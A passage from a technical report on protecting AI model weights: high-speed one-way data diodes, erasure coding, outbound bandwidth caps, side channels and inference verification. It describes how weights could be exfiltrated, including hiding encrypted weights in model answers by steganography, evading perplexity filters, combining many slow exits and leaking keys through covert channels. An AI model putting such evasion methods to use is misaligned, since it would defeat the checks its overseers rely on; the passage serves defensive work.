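Outward units are the worst ones to duplicate because their speed limits add up. Ten guards limited to 1 Mbps each can together send 10 Mbps, and a monitor that watches them one at a time could miss a theft spread across all ten. The outward research traffic fits through a single unit, so a developer has little reason to install more, except perhaps a spare that stays disconnected until the first fails. Any extra guards for training data should be physically one-way, even though High Speed Guard and similar products can carry traffic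 in both directions.

A developer could also have many ordinary servers in the staging area scan files in parallel, then send the approved files through a single fast diode. This leaves one boundary device to assess instead of nine or 75. The scanning servers would be on the less protected side, though, where an attacker could more easily take one over and approve a malicious file. To guard against that, the developer could require signed approvals from two scanners built on different software, and have a simple device at the diode's entrance reject any file without both signatures.

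## What would a one-way link at hundreds of gigabits per second require?

The inward research traffic estimated earlier peaks at about 33 Gbps, so a developer could manage with today's diodes, but a faster link would save time. At 400 Gbps, 10 petabytes of images, audio and video would arrive in 2.3 days instead of four weeks, and the example model would cross in 20 seconds. The products described above carry at most 100 Gbps per link. A developer who wanted a faster link would have to adapt ordinary network parts, whose designers assumed every link runs in both directions.

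### Lanes, brightness levels and error correction

A 400 Gbps transceiver divides the data among parallel lanes. Intel's (2024) guide to its Ethernet circuits for FPGAs lists versions with eight lanes of 50 Gbps and with four of 100 Gbps. An 800 Gbps link typically has eight lanes of 100 Gbps. Each lane can have its own fibre, or several lanes can share one by using different wavelengths of light. An ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) amendment to the Ethernet standard covers 400 Gbps links that carry 100 Gbps on each wavelength. Sharing suits a diode because only one fibre has to cross the boundary.

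Slower links switch the light between bright and dim, so each pulse carries one bit. A 400 Gbps link uses four brightness levels (PAM4), so each pulse carries two bits. Each of the link's four lanes sends about 53 billion pulses a second, or 106 Gbps, of which 100 Gbps is data.

Four levels are harder to tell apart than two, and an acceptable link may get about one bit in 4,000 wrong. The sender therefore adds 30 check symbols to every 514 data symbols, which lets the receiver correct up to 15 wrong symbols in each group of 544. This method, called forward error correction, needs no reply from the receiver, so it works through a diode unchanged. However, it corrects only errors that occur on the fibre and cannot restore a packet that the receiving computer drops.

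### Where Ethernet expects an answer

Other parts of an Ethernet link do depend on the far end.

| Step | What an ordinary link expects | What a one-way link can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Link detection | Incoming light at both ends | Give the sending port light from its own side |
| Training | Requests from the far end to adjust the signal | Use fixed settings chosen at installation |
| Fault signalling | Fault reports from the far end | Use a mode in which the port keeps sending regardless |
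| Flow control | Requests to pause when the far end falls behind | Cap the sender's speed |

Fault signalling causes the most trouble. When an Ethernet port detects a fault on its receiving side, it stops sending data and continuously transmits a fault report instead (IEEE 802.3, 2016). The sending port of a diode never receives light from the far side, so an unmodified port would report a fault forever and never send data.

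Engineers anticipated this problem while designing 10 Gbps Ethernet. One of them suggested on the IEEE 802.3 mailing list that chip makers add a non-standard mode for one-way optical links, in which the port ignores the fault and keeps transmitting. The IEEE 802.3 standard later added an official one-way mode, but only for 100 Mbps, 1 Gbps and 10 Gbps equipment. When someone asked about faster links on the IEEE 802.3 list in 2010, a member replied that fault signalling at 40 and 100 Gbps supports only two-way operation.

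At higher speeds, a designer therefore depends on what each chip maker offers. Intel's *Link Fault Signaling* describes Ethernet circuits that can run at 400 Gbps and leave fault signalling off unless the user enables it. The circuits also have a one-way mode, but it has had a serious defect. According to Altera, the former Intel business that now sells the circuits, the sending path became unusable whenever the receiving link was down, as it always is on a diode's sending port. The defect affected every speed except 10 Gbps, so tests run only at that speed would not have revealed it. Altera issued a patch for one version of its design software and planned to fix the problem in a later release.

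A loop of fibre avoids the special mode. In Menoher's design, the sending card has two transceivers. A splitter divides the first one's light between the receiving card across the boundary and the second transceiver. The second transceiver sends its own light back to the first, which then works as if it had an ordinary two-way link. The second transceiver ignores the data it receives because they are addressed to the receiving card. Menoher's drawings show 10 Gbps parts, but the patent allows for parts of other speeds. At 400 Gbps, the loop would need a second expensive transceiver. An even splitter would also send only half the light down each branch, but a transceiver built to reach 2 or 10 kilometres should have enough light to spare for the few metres between two racks.

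Link training matters mainly on copper cables, where a receiver sends requests to the far transmitter to reshape its signal. Optical receivers on 100 Gbps lanes adapt by themselves. Transceivers with 200 Gbps lanes may add exchanges at start-up, so a buyer should check for these before choosing a four-lane 800 Gbps model.

### One lost frame in a million

Flow control is easy to switch off, but without it a receiver that falls behind starts dropping data, and the sender never finds out. Suppose the example model crosses in Ethernet frames that carry 9,000 bytes each. That makes 111 million frames. If one frame in a million disappears at random, about 111 go missing. The probability that every frame arrives is

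(1 − 10⁻⁶)^111,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹¹¹ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁸

so the transfer would practically never succeed. For even a 50% chance of a complete copy, the loss rate would have to fall to about one in 160 million.

Losing 9,000 of a trillion weights might not noticeably harm the model, but if the data is compressed, everything after the gap may be unreadable. A signature over the whole file would also no longer match, so the receiving side would have to reject the file.

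The sender could transmit everything twice, so that a frame would be missing only if both copies disappeared. That would happen to one frame in a trillion, and the whole transfer would fail about once in 9,000 attempts. Sending two copies doubles the traffic, but erasure coding can achieve almost the same reliability with 0.3% extra traffic.

### How RaptorQ rebuilds missing frames

A simple erasure code sends two numbers, such as 5 and 3, followed by their sum, 8. A receiver that gets any two of the three can work out the missing one. RaptorQ does this for thousands of packets at a time. *RaptorQ Forward Error Correction Scheme for Object Delivery* (Luby, Shokrollahi and colleagues, 2011) defines it as an internet standard, RFC 6330.

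The sender cuts a file into blocks and each block into *K* pieces of equal size, called symbols. It normally puts one symbol in each packet. It sends the original symbols unchanged, then adds as many repair symbols as it likes, each computed from a combination of the originals. To the receiver, every symbol that arrives is an equation, and the original symbols are the unknowns. It needs at least *K* equations to solve for *K* unknowns. Occasionally some of the equations repeat information already in the others, so one or two spare symbols help:

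| Symbols received | Decoding fails at most |
|---|---|
| *K* | Once in 100 |
| *K* + 1 | Once in 10,000 |
| *K* + 2 | Once in 1,000,000 |

Suppose the sender adds three repair frames to each block of 1,000. The example model fills about 111,000 blocks, and about one block in a thousand loses a frame. A block that loses one frame still has two more than it needs, so decoding it fails at most one time in a million. The chance that at least one block in the whole model fails is about one in 8,500.

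RaptorQ also limits the size of a file, which can have at most 256 blocks of up to 56,403 symbols each. With the largest permitted symbols, the limit is 946 gigabytes, slightly less than the size of the example model. With one 9,000-byte symbol per frame, the limit is about 130 gigabytes, so the sender would have to split the model into at least eight files.

The calculation above assumes that losses are independent, but Story and den Besten found that they often come in clusters. At 400 Gbps, a frame arrives every 180 nanoseconds, so a receiver that stalls for a millisecond can miss about 5,600 frames in a row. That would ruin about six blocks, and even 10% repair data would not be enough to recover them.

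Interleaving spreads the lost frames across many blocks. The sender prepares 1,000 blocks at once and transmits one frame from each in turn, so each block loses only five or six frames in the same stall. Eight repair frames per block would then be enough in all but about one in a thousand such stalls. The extra traffic stays below 1%, but each end needs about 9 gigabytes of memory to hold the blocks.

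### From Lidi's 10 Gbps to 400

Lidi, the open-source diode program mentioned earlier, uses RaptorQ. According to *Welcome to Lidi’s documentation!*, ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, wrote Lidi to copy files and TCP streams across one-way links quickly and reliably. The agency still maintains it, and ANSSI's *lidi*, a French government record of the source code, shows changes as recent as March 2026.

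ANSSI's *Command line parameters* gives the default block as 60,000 bytes with 6,000 bytes of repair data, which is about 41 original packets and four repair packets at the standard packet size of 1,500 bytes. The developers of one version of Lidi recommend 9,000-byte packets where the network allows them, so that the computers handle fewer packets. They also note that the program generates no repair packets if the repair data would not fill a single packet. Using 9,000-byte packets with the default 6,000 bytes of repair data would therefore remove the protection against loss.

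The same developers designed the program for 10 Gbps or more. At 3 Gbps per sending thread, reaching 400 Gbps would take 134 threads if speed grew in proportion to the number of threads, but nothing published suggests that it would.

docs.rs' *raptorq 2.0.1*, the documentation of a RaptorQ library, shows how much of the work is in the code itself. The tests ran on a fast desktop processor with 1,280-byte symbols.

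| Symbols per block | Encoding speed | Decoding speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19–26 Gbps | 7.1–8.5 Gbps |
| 10,000 | 11–16 Gbps | 5.1–5.7 Gbps |
| 50,000 | 3.7–5.4 Gbps | 2.4–2.5 Gbps |

Larger blocks withstand longer bursts of loss but take more processing. Even with 1,000 symbols per block, a 400 Gbps link would need 15 to 21 times the encoding speed and about 50 times the decoding speed measured in these tests. The results don't include the number of processor cores used, so they can't be converted into a number of servers. The sender has to encode every block. The receiver should have less to do on average because undamaged blocks need no decoding, but it needs spare capacity after a burst of losses.

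A developer could avoid this problem by using many slower streams. Forty pairs of servers, each sending 10 Gbps, could fill a 400 Gbps link. Training data already come as many separate files, and developers usually store large models that way too. A network switch on the sending side would have to merge the streams, and another on the receiving side would have to separate them. The sending switch could drop packets if many servers sent bursts at the same time. An FPGA could instead do the coding in hardware, but engineers would have to design and test it.

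### Receivers that cannot ask for a pause

The network card places arriving packets in a ring buffer, a fixed set of slots in memory, and the operating system empties the slots in turn. ANSSI's *Tweaking parameters* advises setting the ring to its maximum, which is 4,096 slots in the agency's example. At 400 Gbps, 9,000-byte frames would fill the ring in about 0.7 milliseconds.

A second buffer, in the operating system, holds packets until Lidi reads them. ANSSI recommends 97.5 megabytes for it, enough for 127 blocks of 512 packets, which are larger than the 60,000-byte default blocks. With that buffer, Lidi can stall for 78 milliseconds at 10 Gbps without losing data, but for less than 2 milliseconds at 400 Gbps. To cover a one-second stall at 400 Gbps, the buffer would need to be 50 gigabytes.

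Preventing stalls also helps. Lidi's users can reserve processor cores for the threads that receive packets, so that no other task interrupts them. ESnet's *100G Network Tuning*, advice from the US Department of Energy's research network, recommends running the processor at full speed and choosing carefully which cores serve the network card. ESnet also used to recommend larger ring buffers, but no longer does for Linux 6.8 and later. Operators would therefore have to measure losses again after each major software update.

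Storage can be slower than the network. A 400 Gbps link delivers 50 gigabytes per second, and an 800 Gbps link delivers 100. Assuming a solid-state drive can sustain writes of 5 gigabytes per second, 10 drives would have to write in parallel at the lower speed and 20 at the higher. A server with 2 terabytes of memory could hold the whole example model and write it to disk afterwards. Ten petabytes of video would not fit in memory, so on average it could arrive no faster than the drives can store it.

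The sender has to transmit more slowly than the slowest part of the receiving system at its worst moment. Owl Cyber Defense's *dfts 3.0.0.2 performance tuning* describes settings that insert pauses between packets, and log entries that show how long the receiver takes to write each 100 megabytes. Those logs are on the receiving side, so with an inward diode, staff inside the cluster would have to read them and tell the sender's operators to slow down.

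The receiver also cannot check with the sender whether a missing packet is still on its way. Lidi uses one timer to trigger rebuilding a block from whatever has arrived, and another to determine when a transfer has ended. ANSSI's default timeout for abandoning a transfer is half a second, during which a 400 Gbps link delivers another 25 gigabytes. The sender also transmits a short heartbeat message every five seconds, and the receiver raises a warning after ten seconds without one. Half of the example model could go missing in that time, so a faster link would need much shorter timers.

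### Clocks and integrity checks without replies

Computers usually synchronise their clocks by exchanging messages and measuring the round trip. A receiver behind a diode can't reply, so it can only listen to time messages and add an estimated delay. Owl Cyber Defense lists NTP, the standard network time protocol, among those its Talon Torrent diodes support. The fibre adds a steady delay of about 5 microseconds per kilometre, but the proxies add delays that vary. The receiver's clock should still be accurate enough for comparing logs or checking whether a signature has expired. A cluster that needed greater precision could keep its own atomic clock. The optical link needs no shared clock, since the receiver takes its timing from the pulses of light.

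A damaged packet can do more harm than a missing one. Luby and colleagues warn that a single corrupted packet can ruin an entire decoded file, because the decoder combines it with the others. Lidi's developers add that RaptorQ may not detect the damage if too few repair packets arrive. They advise leaving the operating system's UDP checksum on, so that damaged packets are treated as lost. But this checksum has only 16 bits and misses about one in 65,000 randomly damaged packets.

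Luby and colleagues therefore recommend sending a digitally signed SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit fingerprint of the file. The receiver recomputes the hash after decoding and releases the file only if the hash matches and the signature is valid. If one processor core can hash 2 gigabytes per second, keeping up with 400 Gbps takes 25 cores, so each file should have its own hash to let the cores work in parallel.

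They also recommend authenticating individual packets, for example with the TESLA protocol. The sender reveals each key only after transmitting the packets that the key protects. The receiver must be sure that the key was still secret when the packets arrived, which requires roughly synchronised clocks. An attacker who could shift the receiver's clock could weaken this check.

The simplest remedy for files that fail their check is for the sender to repeat every transfer on a fixed schedule, so the receiver never has to send anything. Sending the example model a second time takes only another 20 seconds. The receiver could instead request the damaged file through the cluster's outward path, but this would create a covert channel. Choosing one file out of 1,000 conveys about 10 bits, so a malicious program could leak a 256-bit key by falsely reporting 26 damaged files.

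### Checking that nothing can go backward

The Fox diode contains no software, but a 400 Gbps transceiver contains a signal processor and a microcontroller, whose firmware the owner can usually update. The server reads the transceiver's sensors and changes its settings through a management connection. An ordinary transceiver has both a laser and a light sensor. Firmware can turn the laser off, but an attacker who replaces the firmware can turn it on again. On an inward link, malware inside the cluster could use the receiving transceiver's laser to send weights out if something at the other end could detect the light. Using a single fibre does not rule this out, because some transceivers send and receive over one fibre at different wavelengths.

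A receiver with no laser is much safer than one with a disabled laser. Each of Patton's 100 Gbps modules contains either a transmitting or a receiving optical assembly, so the receiving version should have no laser to turn on. In Menoher's design, the receiving card keeps a working transmitter with nothing plugged into it, so the protection depends on nobody connecting a fibre. Cliche and colleagues built their links inside an FPGA, and those links stay one-way only as long as nobody changes the chip's configuration.

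Some weaker return paths would remain even without a laser on the receiving side. A transmitting assembly usually contains a light sensor that helps keep the laser's brightness steady, and the transceiver reports the sensor's readings to the server. Light coming back along the fibre might disturb these readings. A receiver's light sensor can also glow faintly if the electronics drive current through it. These effects are unlikely to carry a terabyte, but they might carry something as small as a cryptographic key. An optical isolator, a passive component that lets light through in one direction and blocks most of it in the other, would weaken both paths.

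A developer could check a link as follows:

1. X-ray every module before installing it, and open a few from each batch, to confirm that the receiving modules contain no laser.
2. Load hostile firmware onto a spare receiving module, try every setting, and measure any light that leaves its fibre port, at all the wavelengths the fibre can carry.
3. Shine light backward into a sending module and see whether any reading available to its server changes.
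4. Trace the power and management wiring to confirm that it does not join the two sides.
5. Seal the installed modules, and repeat the checks whenever someone replaces one.

The second test can only set an upper limit on a leak. Suppose the light meter misses anything weaker than 100 picowatts (a picowatt is a trillionth of a watt). At a common wavelength of 1,310 nanometres, that is about 660 million photons per second. If a very sensitive detector needed 1,000 photons for each bit, this light could carry 660 kilobits per second and leak the example model in about 140 days. An isolator that let through a thousandth of the light would extend this to almost 400 years. The thief would have to install such a detector on the sending side, where an inspector might find it.

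Servers have their own baseboard management controllers, which are small separate computers that let administrators control a server remotely, even when it is off. These controllers often have their own network ports and can update the firmware of other components. Like the proxies, the controllers on the two sides need separate administration, and physically disconnecting them after installation would be safer still.

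Housing both sides in one box makes this harder to check. Owl Cyber Defense's 10 and 50 Gbps Talon Torrent systems use a twin server, two computers in one case. Twin servers commonly share power supplies and sometimes management hardware, so an inspector would have to establish what the two halves have in common. The 100 Gbps version uses two separate servers, which the developer can put in different rooms.

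## How slow must the outward path be to keep the weights in?

A faster inward link saves an AI developer time, but spare capacity on the outward path mostly helps a thief. The research results estimated earlier need only about 0.25 Mbps, far less than commercial diodes and guards can carry, and a hardware-enforced cap on outbound speed removes the excess. If everything that has to leave the cluster is far smaller than the weights, the cap can be low enough that stealing them takes months or years, even if the thief controls every computer inside and nobody notices.

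### From a blog post to a draft control

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), a post for the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt compared a model's size with everything it would write in its lifetime. A developer who expects a model to write far more text than it read in training should usually spend more on training a better model. Under a common rule for efficient training, a model has about one parameter for every 20 tokens it reads in training. Greenblatt concluded that the lifetime output of a developer's best model probably wouldn't exceed its size by more than a few orders of magnitude, and that compression might make the output smaller than the model.

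As an example, he imagined a future 100-terabyte model that writes a short book for every person on Earth, or 800 trillion tokens in total. If the books could be compressed to 0.1 bits per token, his optimistic guess, they would fill 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size. Without compression, at about 17 bits per token, they would fill 1,700 terabytes.

Greenblatt gave the proposal a 25% chance of cheaply forcing attackers to resort to physical theft and a 60% chance of being a useful defence even without strong guarantees. He said that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post.

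Anthropic adopted a version of the idea in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3. *Activating ASL3 protections* lists "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures. Security systems can block outbound traffic when its volume looks suspicious, so the controls still depend partly on detection. Anthropic hopes to lower the limits until a thief would struggle to finish copying the weights before being caught, but the announcement gives no figures. To build the controls, the company had to find out what data leaves its systems, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. The fuller report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes the security measures as protection against non-state attackers, a weaker threat than the states that SL5 is meant to resist.

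The draft SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, sets a harder limit. Its control SC-7(10), adapted from NIST's "Prevent Exfiltration" control, requires a physical cap that works "even if attempts go undetected". The draft also calls for monitoring, but the cap has to hold if the monitoring fails. The cap is meant to make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", but the draft doesn't define how long that is, and its appendix lists the bandwidth threshold as an open question.

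### Theft times for the example model

A developer can estimate the time a theft would take with one formula:

time = weight size after compression ÷ (cap × share of the channel a thief can use)

The table assumes that the thief can use the whole channel. The first column of times is for the example model as stored, and the others are for compressed copies.

| Outbound cap | 8 bits per weight | 4 bits | 1.15 bits | 0.1 bits |
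|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbps | 80 seconds | 40 seconds | 12 seconds | 1 second |
| 100 Mbps | 22 hours | 11 hours | 3 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 Mbps | 93 days | 46 days | 13 days | 28 hours |
| 100 kbps | 2.5 years | 1.3 years | 133 days | 12 days |
| 10 kbps | 25 years | 13 years | 3.6 years | 116 days |

A thief who hides weights inside genuine answers can use only part of the channel's capacity. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a tenth of it for text, because published methods can hide up to 5 bits in a word that takes about 40 bits to store. That would make every time in the table ten times longer. A developer shouldn't rely on this when setting the cap, though, since malware that controls the enclave's output could discard the genuine results and send only weights. Researchers would probably notice missing results long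 before 93 days had passed, but the cap is meant to protect the weights even if they don't.

### How far a thief can compress the weights

Developers usually compress a model to run efficiently straight away, but a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compressed it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then trained it on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the data behind the original. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

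Compression worked less well on the larger model, Qwen2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. At about 1.5 bits per weight, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% on a test where guessing scores 25%. However, the repair used only 50 million tokens, so more training might have closed some of the gap.

Brown and colleagues also suggest that a thief could compress some models 100-fold or more. Their evidence comes mainly from Llama-3-70B, whose compressed weights stayed close to the originals even at 0.1 bits each. They did not test whether the rebuilt model still worked, so the attack in the table's last column is undemonstrated but worth planning for. The example model starts at 8 bits per weight instead of 16, so compressing it to 1.15 bits makes it only seven times smaller.

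Making weights harder to compress doesn't help much yet. Brown and colleagues trained a small model to resist compression, which made it 3–10% harder to compress. Greenblatt suggested regularly rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so that pieces copied on different days would not fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could easily undo such a change for a single layer, although recovering a whole model seemed much harder.

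### Several slow exits add up to a fast one

The cap in the formula has to apply to the total traffic through all exits. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a thief who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If every server had its own 100 kbps exit, the whole example model would leak in 2.2 hours. The limiter therefore has to sit where all of an enclave's outward traffic meets. Enclaves that hold copies of the same model also need a joint limit, because five of them with 100 kbps each could leak it in about six months.

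Some exits are not network cables at all. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys ways to signal out of a data center:

- Radio signals from ordinary memory chips have carried 100 kbps through a 15-centimetre concrete wall.
- Sound has carried 17 Mbps through about 6 centimetres of steel, using purpose-built devices on both sides.
- Software that varies a processor's power consumption has sent 1 kbps along power lines.

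The radio channel is as fast as an outward path capped at 100 kbps, so a thief using both would need half the time to steal the weights. Lowering the cap further would achieve little until the owner shielded the building.

MIRI, a US institute that studies risks from AI, expects that enclosures, filters, jamming and inspections could limit hidden channels to a few kilobits per second for less than 1% of the cluster's cost. At 5 kbps, sending out the example model's weights would take 51 years. MIRI's estimate comes from a three-week study of a different problem, how inspectors could verify an international agreement. In that setting a cheat loses if caught even once, whereas a spy agency that steals weights may not mind being caught afterwards.

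### A patient thief

A cap only slows the theft, so a thief who stays undetected eventually gets all the weights. Operations that RAND classes as OC5 last several years, which is long enough to extract the weights at 100 kbps. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues argue that the model may lose its value before such a slow leak finishes. If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, then after two and a half years an equally good model will need about a fourteenth of the original computing. Stealing the model would then save much less computing, although a state might still want the copy to look for weaknesses in systems that use the model.

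A longer theft also gives defenders more chances to discover it. If they have a probability *p* of noticing it on any day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^T, where *T* is the number of days required. Brown and colleagues apply this to a public service running a 1.8-trillion-parameter model, where the thief controls 200,000 accounts and has a 0.1% chance of being detected each day. Under their assumptions, stealing the weights through text alone takes 6,000 days and has a 0.25% chance of success. If the thief first compresses the weights 32-fold, the theft takes 188 days and has an 83% chance of success. The daily chance of detection is a guess, and they caution that it would probably rise if the thief sent more data.

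A developer can also use the formula in reverse to choose a cap. To keep the example model safe for two years from a thief who uses the entire channel, the developer would have to cap it at 63 kbps if the thief can compress the weights to 4 bits each, or 18 kbps at 1.15 bits. Both caps are well below the 250 kbps estimated for research traffic, a rate at which the 4-bit copy would get out in about six months and the 1.15-bit copy in 53 days. The developer would have to send less data, accept a shorter period of protection, or count on detecting the theft.

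### Shrinking the legitimate traffic

Compression can help the defender too, because text compresses well. Greenblatt proposed putting copies of a weaker model, whose theft the developer could accept, on both sides of the boundary. The copies predict each token of a text, and a method called arithmetic coding uses fewer bits for tokens to which they assign a high probability. A token with predicted probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so one with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 99% takes about 0.014 bits. The receiving copy makes the same predictions, so the exact text can be recovered.

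In a small test for Greenblatt's post, this compression reduced weak models' outputs to less than 1 bit per token, but the results suggested that reaching 0.1 bits would need further measures. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured compression on real conversations with chatbots. An ordinary open model compressed the text to 18% of its original size, and versions adapted to particular topics reached 9%. When a model first rewrote its answers more briefly, those for mathematics and coding problems compressed to about 3%.

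They also tried sending only ten yes-or-no answers. A small model attempts a problem, asks a stronger model ten questions about its attempt, and then revises it. Depending on the test, this let the small model solve between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had failed and a stronger one had solved. But much of the benefit came from the small model rechecking its work. On one algebra test, it did slightly better when it answered its own questions than when the stronger model did. The method is too unreliable to replace full answers.

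Lossless compression alone would greatly reduce research traffic, most of which is sampled transcripts. If the transcripts compressed to 9% of their original size, the daily total would fall from 2.7 gigabytes to about 0.5, or an average of 47 kbps. That would fit under the 63 kbps cap, although transcripts of agents at work may compress less well than chat. The guard would have to decompress the text before inspecting it, and the savings would help protect the weights only if the developer lowered the cap.

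Keeping the weights in is much harder when the model serves a large public. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), Rinberg guesses that OpenAI sends out about 1 terabyte of text a day, which is as large as the example model. Compressing that text to a tenth of its size would let the developer lower the cap to a tenth as well, so stealing the weights would take at least ten days instead of one.

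### Secrets too small for the cap to protect

The cap protects large files much better than small ones. At 100 kbps, the times range from milliseconds to more than a century:

| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 100 kbps |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 3 milliseconds |
| One-page description of a training method | 3 KB | A quarter of a second |
| Adapter for an existing model | 100 MB | 2.2 hours |
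| Model with 10 billion parameters, at 4 bits each | 5 GB | 4.6 days |
| Model with 100 billion parameters, at 8 bits each | 100 GB | 93 days |
| SmolLM3's post-training data | 150 GB | 139 days |
| Text training data | 60 TB | 152 years |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that customises a model. If the underlying model is public, the adapter may be the only secret worth stealing, and a cap barely protects it because it is so small. Bulk training data is safer than the weights, but a thief could pick out the most valuable part and compress it.

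Smaller models also make the cap less protective. In a note added later to *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt found the strategy somewhat less compelling because developers, particularly OpenAI, had begun to favour smaller models. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters. Such models often write long reasoning before they answer, but users don't usually need to see it, so it can stay inside the cluster, which partly offsets the loss of protection.

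A thief may not need the original weights. A 100 kbps channel carries about 1 gigabyte a day, or some 270 million tokens of uncompressed text, which a rival could use to train an imitation. Brown and colleagues note that models copied from answers alone usually perform much worse than the original. Malware inside the cluster could instead train a small imitation there and send out its weights, and sending them might take only days. Greenblatt thinks the training would be hard to hide because it would occupy many GPUs for some time. Malware could also leave the model in place and use it to answer the thief's questions, which Greenblatt considers less harmful than losing the weights but still a serious problem.

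### A limiter simple enough to inspect

Network switches and firewalls can already limit traffic, but anyone with an administrator's password can change the limit. Greenblatt suggests a cable that physically cannot carry data quickly. Thiergart and colleagues require the limit to be enforced in hardware but don't specify a circuit.

One possible design uses a flip-flop, a basic circuit that copies its input at each tick of a clock and holds that value until the next tick. A light sensor would pass data from the enclave to the flip-flop, whose output would switch a light on or off. With 100,000 ticks a second, the device would pass at most 100 kbps, however fast the enclave sends. That limit includes anything hidden in the timing of messages, because a pause is also a series of ticks. The device would need no software, settings or network address. It could send its clock signal into the enclave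 so that the sender can change each bit at the right time.

The clock would have to be inside the sealed box, since a thief who could speed it up could raise the cap. The output light would need its own power supply, so that nothing in the enclave could signal by varying its brightness. To test the limiter, an inspector could feed it a much faster signal and check with an oscilloscope that the output never changes twice within 10 microseconds. NIST control SC-7(10) already calls for repeated exfiltration tests, at intervals each organisation chooses.

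Greenblatt also proposes splitting the light in the outgoing fibre and sending it to several independent monitors. Some of them could be simple devices built from scratch, with a display for staff to read and no network connection. They could count the total data sent, which a rate limiter doesn't do.

A faster link with a daily quota would be more convenient. A 10-megabyte file takes 13 minutes at 100 kbps but less than a second at 100 Mbps, and a counter could close the faster link after 1 gigabyte a day. If the counter failed, though, the thief could take the example model in 22 hours. A slow link can't fail this way, so it seems the better choice unless the quota is small and the counter is well tested.

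### What researchers do when the cap is full

When researchers produce more data than the cap allows, the excess waits inside the enclave. A 100 kbps link carries 1.08 gigabytes a day, so the uncompressed research traffic would leave 11 gigabytes waiting after a week. Clearing that backlog would take more than ten days even if nobody added to it.

The developer can send the most urgent data first. A set of evaluation scores would take 16 seconds to send, while the full transcripts behind it would take almost two days. Researchers who need the transcripts could read them on computers next to the cluster. Greenblatt proposes a separate zone for such staff, with its own limit on what leaves it. Agents that act outside the enclave would send an estimated 20 Mbps of commands, 200 times the cap, so their environments would have to move inside.

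Some urgent files will be too large to send under the cap. Thiergart and colleagues would send those on encrypted disks, but a disk can hold the entire model, so each such transfer needs strict checks. Raising the cap for a busy week would be easier, so it is useful to have a limiter with no settings to change.

Setting the cap well above normal traffic avoids queues, but a reader of Rinberg's post pointed out that a thief can use the spare capacity. If honest traffic averages 47 kbps under a 100 kbps cap, the thief can take the other 53 kbps without delaying anyone and have a 4-bit copy of the example model in about two and a half years. With a tighter cap, the same theft would delay researchers' files, which would give somebody a reason to investigate.

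## Can inspection find weights hidden in permitted outbound traffic?

An outbound cap slows a thief down, but it doesn't check what the data contains. The thief can hide stolen weights inside files that the guard is supposed to release, such as a model's answers or a table of training metrics. If the enclave's owner could find this data, or leave less room for it, stealing the weights would take longer under the same cap.

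### What the traffic alone can reveal

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message in innocent-looking data. Weights sent openly would instead appear as long strings of numbers in an answer to a customer, and a simple pattern search would find them. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is and flags anything too surprising for ordinary conversation. Rinberg and colleagues, whose 2025 paper supplied the example of 10,000 leaking servers, regard both filters as first defences that take few resources to run but that a capable thief can evade.

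A thief hiding weights in permitted traffic would encrypt them first. Well-encrypted data look like random bits, so a filter can't recognise them as weights. A language model's answers are also partly random, because the software picks each token at random from several plausible ones. If the encrypted bits influence some of those picks, the text can still read normally.

If ordinary cryptography works, then for any practical inspector there is a way to hide messages so that the inspector flags them hardly more often than honest ones. This is how Rinberg and colleagues restate a result that the cryptographers Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved in 2002. The scheme in the proof would be too slow to use, but practical methods for language models can hide almost as much.

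The hidden message cannot exceed the entropy of the text, which measures in bits how unpredictable the text is. A choice between two equally likely next tokens can carry one bit, while a token the model is certain of carries none.

If a model's text averages 1 bit of entropy per token, as Greenblatt's small compression test roughly suggested, a service producing 1 million tokens per second could leak the example model in 93 days. An inspector who saw only the text might never know. The owner could reduce the leak by shortening answers or making the model less random, but neither step would reveal it.

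### Replaying an answer with the same seed

Unlike an ordinary inspector, the model's owner can repeat the computation. The software takes its random numbers from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, so the same model, prompt and seed should produce the same tokens every time. Text that looks partly random to an outsider therefore contains almost no free choices that could hide a message from someone with the weights and the seed.

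Rinberg and colleagues built a detection system on this idea, known as inference verification. They assume that the thief controls the inference server and can alter everything it sends. Their system works as follows:

1. A gateway between the inference server and the users logs every prompt, answer and seed. It lets no answer out without a matching prompt.
2. A separate verification server picks logged answers at random.
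3. It runs each prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model and obtains the probabilities of the next token at every position.
4. Using the logged seed, it works out which token the model should have chosen at each position and compares that with the token actually sent.
5. Security staff investigate large discrepancies.

The verifier always uses the server's actual output as its context. If it generated its own answer instead, one early difference ("the cat sat on" versus "the cat sat beside") would make all the later words differ too.

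Checking is also faster than writing, because the model can process an existing text in one pass instead of token by token. Rinberg and colleagues report that it is three to five times faster for short texts. Checking every answer would therefore add very roughly a fifth to a third to the computing time needed to generate them.

Checking a random sample takes much less work than checking every answer. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The verifier still has to recognise the hidden data, which is the difficult part.

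### Honest servers do not match exactly

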